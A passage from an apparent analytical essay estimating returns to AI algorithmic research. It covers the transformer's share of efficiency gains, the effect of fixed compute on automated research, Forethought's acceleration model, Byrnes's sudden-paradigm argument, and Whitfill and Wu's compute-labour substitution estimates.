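| Fixed budget of 10^16: about 20× in 11 years | 0.27 | −75% | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With OpenAI's effort, r is below 1 in every row, however the transformer is treated. With the slower growth in effort, r stays above 1 after the transformer is removed, even if its contribution is at the top of its uncertainty range. Only the small-budget figures bring r below 1. Switching between the effort series changes r by a factor of 1.8, more than removing the transformer does in either version.

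Comparing the fixed-budget rows with the 22,000× figure requires some caution because they differ in more than budget. The rows come from Gundlach and colleagues' tally of known inventions, which leaves out better data and tokenizers, while the 22,000× comes from published models. The rows also rest on the assumption that effort grew at the same average rate over eleven years as over nine. Within the tally, going from the large budget to 10^16 operations lowers r by 63%, so budget size matters a great deal on its own.

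The compromise from the previous section credits each invention with its gain at the budgets of the year developers adopted it, and gave roughly 500×. Over eleven years that is 0.56 a year, a cut of 49%. This is probably the fairest tally of what research added, because it excludes gains that came only from later growth in budgets and keeps those that developers could use at once.

### What a jump does to later growth

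The shortcut assumes steady growth, which a sudden jump interrupts. We can use the full model to predict what happens next, but the prediction below is our derivation from the equation, not a published finding about the transformer.

Multiply both sides of the model by β · A^β. The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and A disappears from the right side:

d(A^β)/dt = βθ · E^λ

Integrating from the time of the jump gives

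A^β = A0^β + βθ ∫E^λ dt

where A0 is the starting level. Effort therefore adds the same amount to A^β in any given period, whether A is high or low. Now let an invention multiply A0 by J. The same addition is a smaller fraction of a larger total, so growth right after the jump is

θ · (J · A0)^(−β) · E^λ = J^(−β) × the former growth rate

If J = 7.2 and β = 0.5, growth after the jump falls to 37% of its former rate. This β is close to the 0.48 that Erdil and colleagues fitted for chess. Growth slows because the jump brings researchers sooner to a point where improvements are harder to find.

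The lead over the old path also shrinks. If efficiency was doubling every 8 months before the jump and effort keeps growing as before, the lead after t years is

[1 + (J^β − 1) · e^(−β · g_A · t)]^(1/β)

For J = 7.2, this gives:

| β | Growth just after the jump | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 3 years | Lead after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% of former rate | 5.0× | 2.8× | 1.7× |
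| 0.5 | 37% | 4.0× | 1.8× | 1.15× |
| 1 | 14% | 3.2× | 1.3× | 1.01× |

Forethought's median assumptions imply a β of 0.25, and Erdil and colleagues' central estimate for computer vision is about 1, with a very wide interval.

This undermines the simple subtraction in the earlier table, which removes the full 7.2× from a total that ends in 2023 and so assumes that the whole lead was still there. With β = 0.5, the lead would have shrunk to 1.15× after six years, and removing that lowers r by 1.4% instead of 20%. With β = 0.25, the cut is 5%. If the model is right and the transformer was a pure jump, including it has little effect on an average over a long period.

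The result doesn't depend on where the jump came from. In the random version of the model that Erdil and colleagues use for chess, a lucky discovery also adds to A^β and slows expected growth afterward.

### If growth didn't slow down

A purely one-time gain from the transformer should have been followed by a visible slowdown. With β = 0.5, efficiency would have grown only 82-fold in the six years after the switch, compared with 512-fold at the old pace, and the average doubling time would have risen from 8 months to 11.3. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown after 2018, though their test was weak. Taken at face value, their result means something offset or hid the slowdown.

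Effort (E) may have risen enough to compensate. To keep growth at its old rate, E would have had to jump above its trend by a factor of J^(1/r). If r is 1, that is 7.2×, or about 20 months of growth at OpenAI's recent pace. Spending on language models rose quickly after 2018, but over several years, so growth should still have dipped in the meantime.

Research may also have become more productive. If θ rose by J^β, or 2.7× for β = 0.5, growth would have continued at the same rate as without the transformer, and the lead would have become permanent. This is plausible if the transformer replaced a nearly exhausted set of ideas with a fresh one. The model assumes that difficulty depends only on the level of A, but researchers in 2018 were improving a new architecture that few people had worked on, and they may have found it easier to improve than the LSTM. In that case the full 7.2× stays in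 the 2023 total, and the 20% cut in r is right for an analyst who expects no more such inventions.

A small β would also explain the record. With β = 0.1, growth falls only to 82% of its former rate, a drop that none of the available tests could detect. But a small β requires either a large r or a small λ. If λ is 0.6, r would be 6, far above what the growth rates of efficiency and effort suggest. If r is near 1, λ has to be about 0.1, and doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by just 7%. That seems too low for a field whose companies compete so hard to hire researchers, although the US productivity data is consistent with a λ of zero.

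The remaining possibility is that A is mismeasured and growth did slow down. Rising compute budgets could have hidden the slowdown by increasing the transformer's gain. The comparisons at fixed performance, which remove most of this effect, gave doubling times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, and the model with β = 0.5 predicts about 10 months for 2019 to 2023. The match is rough, but this explanation requires no unusual values for effort, θ or β, and it seems the most likely of the four. If so, the 22,000× figure overstates what researchers produced, and the true r is closer to the values in the lower rows of the sensitivity table than to the value in the top row.

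## What the attribution implies if research is automated and compute is fixed

If AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same, software would arguably improve more slowly than past trends suggest. Most of the measured gains came from methods whose advantage over older ones grows with training compute, and developers got those gains because their compute budgets kept rising, which wouldn't happen in a software-only acceleration.

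Gundlach and colleagues similarly write that efficiency gains require continued investment in compute, which implies that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. This seems right for methods that researchers already know, but the size of the slowdown is much less certain. For methods that nobody has found yet, it is open to dispute whether limits on compute would slow progress at all.

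### Did most of the gains depend on scale?

The claim that most of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer and the corrected split between parameters and data is based mainly on extrapolated curves, but it holds even if those curves are moderately wrong. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain changed enormously, but these two advances still accounted for most of it. The claim would fail only if a better-trained LSTM nearly matched the transformer's scaling, which the small LSTM runs can't rule out.

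A bigger weakness is that the curves describe only pretraining loss. Forethought considers reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably the largest single advance of the last few years, but nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute. Forethought expects the benefit to depend strongly on scale, partly because small models trained this way stop improving much earlier than large ones, but calls the evidence inconclusive. A clean experiment would be hard to design because this training comes after many choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. The main benefit may also be on problems unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

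Even if small models can't learn much this way, the cause may be their limited ability rather than too little compute. Better data or a better architecture could then overcome that limit on the same chips, so automated researchers could still get a gain that historically came from larger compute budgets.

Better data also helps at a fixed compute budget. In the September 2026 experiments at 10^19 operations, efficiency doubled every 18 months, so substantial progress is possible with fixed compute, even within the transformer era.

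### Seven months or thirteen

Forethought's doubling times for 2017 to 2025 are about 7 months with rising compute and about 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. They are based on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which gave total gains of 21,400× and 155×. The curves in the latest version give roughly 9,000× and 160×, so the doubling times barely change.

Neither figure is a good forecast for a period of fixed compute. At 10^18 operations, the switch to the transformer accounts for about 58× of the 160×, and everything since then for only 2.8×. The table repeats this calculation at 2 × 10^23 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the compute frontier in 2025:

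| Budget, fixed throughout | Total gain, 2017–2025 | Doubling time | Gain after the switch | Doubling time after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 160× | 13 months | 2.8× | 5.4 years |
| 2 × 10^23 | 9,000× | 7 months | 24× | 21 months |

At the larger budget, the total gain is the same as on the historical path because both end with the same methods and the same compute. The difference between 7 and 13 months therefore comes from the size of the budget, not from keeping it fixed. A fixed budget changes only the timing of the gains. A developer with a budget of 2 × 10^23 operations in 2017 would have gained about 370× from the transformer at once, then 24× over the next eight years.

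For automated researchers who start with a large stock of chips and don't find another transformer, 21 months is probably the more relevant figure, though it is still very rough. About 9× of the 24× comes from correcting the split, which partly undid a mistake developers had made only in 2020. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out better data and post-training, and it uses the low 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts.

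The choice of rate also matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement with a cap of 10^24 operations, which assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 243-fold in five years. If it halved every 21 months instead, it would fall about 7-fold, and the cap would remain effective for much longer. The 7-fold figure is probably too low for capability as a whole, for the reasons just given, but the gap between the two figures is large enough that the attribution matters.

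### How much a slower rate would delay an acceleration

A slower historical rate doesn't by itself rule out rapid progress, because automation could multiply it. In its 2025 model, Forethought assumes that AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Its median guess is that software progress would become 8 times faster at first. After that, each doubling of software takes

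2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The parameter p, with a median of 0.3, sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With Forethought's median r of 1.2, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last. With r at half that value, each takes 15% more.

The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement would take in this model, given each of three pre-automation doubling times. The calculation keeps r constant, whereas Forethought lets it fall as software approaches its limits.

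| Doubling time before automation | Time for 1,000× if r = 1.2 | Time for 1,000× if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 13 months | 14 months | 33 months |
| 21 months | 23 months | 53 months |

Forethought's assumption of 3 months covers all software progress, including post-training, while the other two rows cover only pretraining, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the starting rate matters more here than whether r is above 1. Halving r makes the improvement take a little over twice as long, while starting at 21 months instead of 3 makes it take seven times as long. An acceleration that eventually fades out could still bring a very large change first.

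### Why past data may understate later gains

Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If larger training runs make new improvements possible, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to how many improvements remain. If research accelerated only after training runs had reached 10^32 operations, many methods might be available that were not at 10^27. In support, Forethought notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do much that no other primate's can. There is also probably more to gain from organizing 10,000 people well than from organizing ten.

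These analogies are weak evidence at best, and the next improvements could just as well be smaller than the last. The advantage of mixture-of-experts, the most important recent scale-dependent method, grows much more slowly with compute than the transformer's did. The argument supports widening a forecast's range more than it supports raising the central estimate.

It does suggest, though, that progress with fixed compute might be fast at first and slow down sharply later, even if the average rate over the whole period matched the past. When compute stops growing, researchers will have only just reached the largest compute budgets, so the methods that work at that scale will be the least explored. Automated researchers would therefore start with a fresh supply of ideas, but it would not be replenished once they had used it up.

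### Can a fixed stock of chips find them?

Methods that depend on scale are easier to notice in large experiments. Forethought imagines a world that still hadn't discovered the transformer by 2026. A badly built transformer might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times, but nobody could miss the improvement. Researchers with large budgets therefore need less skill to recognize a good idea. With fixed compute, this advantage would stop growing but stay at its current high level.

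Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post about the work of Sanderson and colleagues, reports that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which makes a software-only acceleration less likely. The two scale-dependent advances in Gundlach and colleagues' tally support this only in part. On the fitted curves, an early transformer trained with 10^17 operations was already about 29 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the original base model took only 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train. But the corrected split made almost no difference near 10^19 operations.

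Suppose a developer's largest training run takes 10^26 operations and its research compute is fixed at a third of that per year. Each year's research compute is enough for about 10 million runs the size of the original transformer, or 2,500 runs at the 2023 frontier of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but only a third of the largest run.

Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at 10^22 operations and its gain grows as C^0.33, like the early transformer's. Better tuning alone can change measured efficiency by 2–4×, so researchers might want to see a gain of more than 4× before they trust the method. The gain passes 4× at about 7 × 10^23 operations, and the research budget covers around 50 runs of that size a year. Careful researchers could also detect the trend earlier from a series of smaller runs.

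A fixed stock of compute is probably large enough to find methods like the transformer. Automated researchers could not find a method that breaks even only near 10^26 FLOP unless they could predict its benefit from theory or from smaller runs, where it still performs worse than the alternative.

### Why small gains could also mean sudden progress

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, takes much the same history as support for a sudden jump to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He expects it to come from a new paradigm, fundamentally different from today's language models, rather than from automated work on the current one.

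Byrnes's reasoning concerns an older debate about machine learning. One view, which he loosely associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, is that people quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the state of the art in about three years, given the hardware, data and general software tools of 2017. The opposing view is that any approach leaves a huge number of improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

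If algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018 beyond the transformer and the corrected split, the first view looks better. Byrnes infers that a new paradigm would also get close to its best efficiency soon after someone made it work, without a long period of gradual improvement in which others could see it coming.

In the slow-progress argument, the history of small gains suggests that researchers can't improve an existing approach very far. Byrnes uses the same history to argue that a new approach would not take very long to reach its potential. These conclusions conflict only if automated researchers working with fixed compute are likely to find the new approach themselves, because slow progress could then end abruptly.

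The transformer fits Byrnes's account in that the early version already had most of the modern version's advantage over the LSTM in small runs. But much of its advantage at large scale took years to appear, because developers first had to build up their budgets. A new paradigm would therefore bring a sudden gain only if it needed no more hardware than developers already had. For example, the imaginary developer of 2017 with a 2025 budget gains 370× at once.

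Byrnes expects the new paradigm to rely much less on training data and to need very little compute, which would also let researchers test ideas quickly. These expectations support a sudden jump more strongly than the history of language models does. He doesn't consider the historical analogy very strong evidence, and says that other cases, such as image recognition, might support the opposite conclusion. One commenter on his essay drew the opposite lesson from Gundlach and colleagues' results, arguing that software improvements alone would probably level off at a modest gain, so takeoff would be slow until compute grew massively.

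### Research also needs compute for experiments

Fixed compute could also slow progress by limiting experiments, because researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. A million automated researchers might have too few chips to try out their ideas, even if every invention helped equally at all compute budgets. This limit is separate from the transformer's dependence on scale. Its lead over the LSTM would still stop growing once compute budgets stopped growing, even if researchers could judge ideas perfectly without experiments.

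The severity of this bottleneck depends on how easily labour can replace compute in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. For example, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights on both inputs, an unlimited number of researchers on a fixed stock of chips would achieve only twice as much as the original team.

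Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in each case. In terms of the returns parameter r, the conditions are:

- if σ > 1, r has to be above 1
- if σ = 1, r has to be above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research, so a γ of two-thirds raises the threshold to 3
- if σ < 1, improvements have to get easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible

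To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as it can, its ratio of research compute to staff rises by σ% when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appear to be good substitutes.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The resulting estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

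The two versions differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If an operation costs half as much but frontier runs are ten times larger, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the same period, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper, as one does with substitutes. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, they kept paying for an input that had become more expensive, presumably because their researchers couldn't do without it.

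The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to one-third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, but the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. The second version explains 98% of the variation, partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

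The first version has somewhat better data but is also fragile. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. If the first version were correct, adding the size of frontier runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the result so much. This favors the second version, but only weakly, since both could be wrong.

Forethought's estimate of r also accounts for the number of near-frontier experiments, but the effect is much milder. Forethought argues that growing compute hadn't let researchers run more of these experiments, because frontier runs grew too. Holding compute fixed would therefore make little difference, and Forethought lowers r only from 4 to 3 for this reason. But this argument relies on a comparison with past human research. A shortage that hardly mattered then could become the main constraint if the number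 of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of experiments stays the same.

Better software might loosen the constraint by letting each experiment use less compute. If a laboratory holds its frontier models at a fixed level of capability and tests ideas at that level, doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Explosive growth then requires only r > 1, even if labour can't replace compute at all. This works much less well if the best remaining methods depend on scale, because experiments that use fewer operations may be too small to reveal them.
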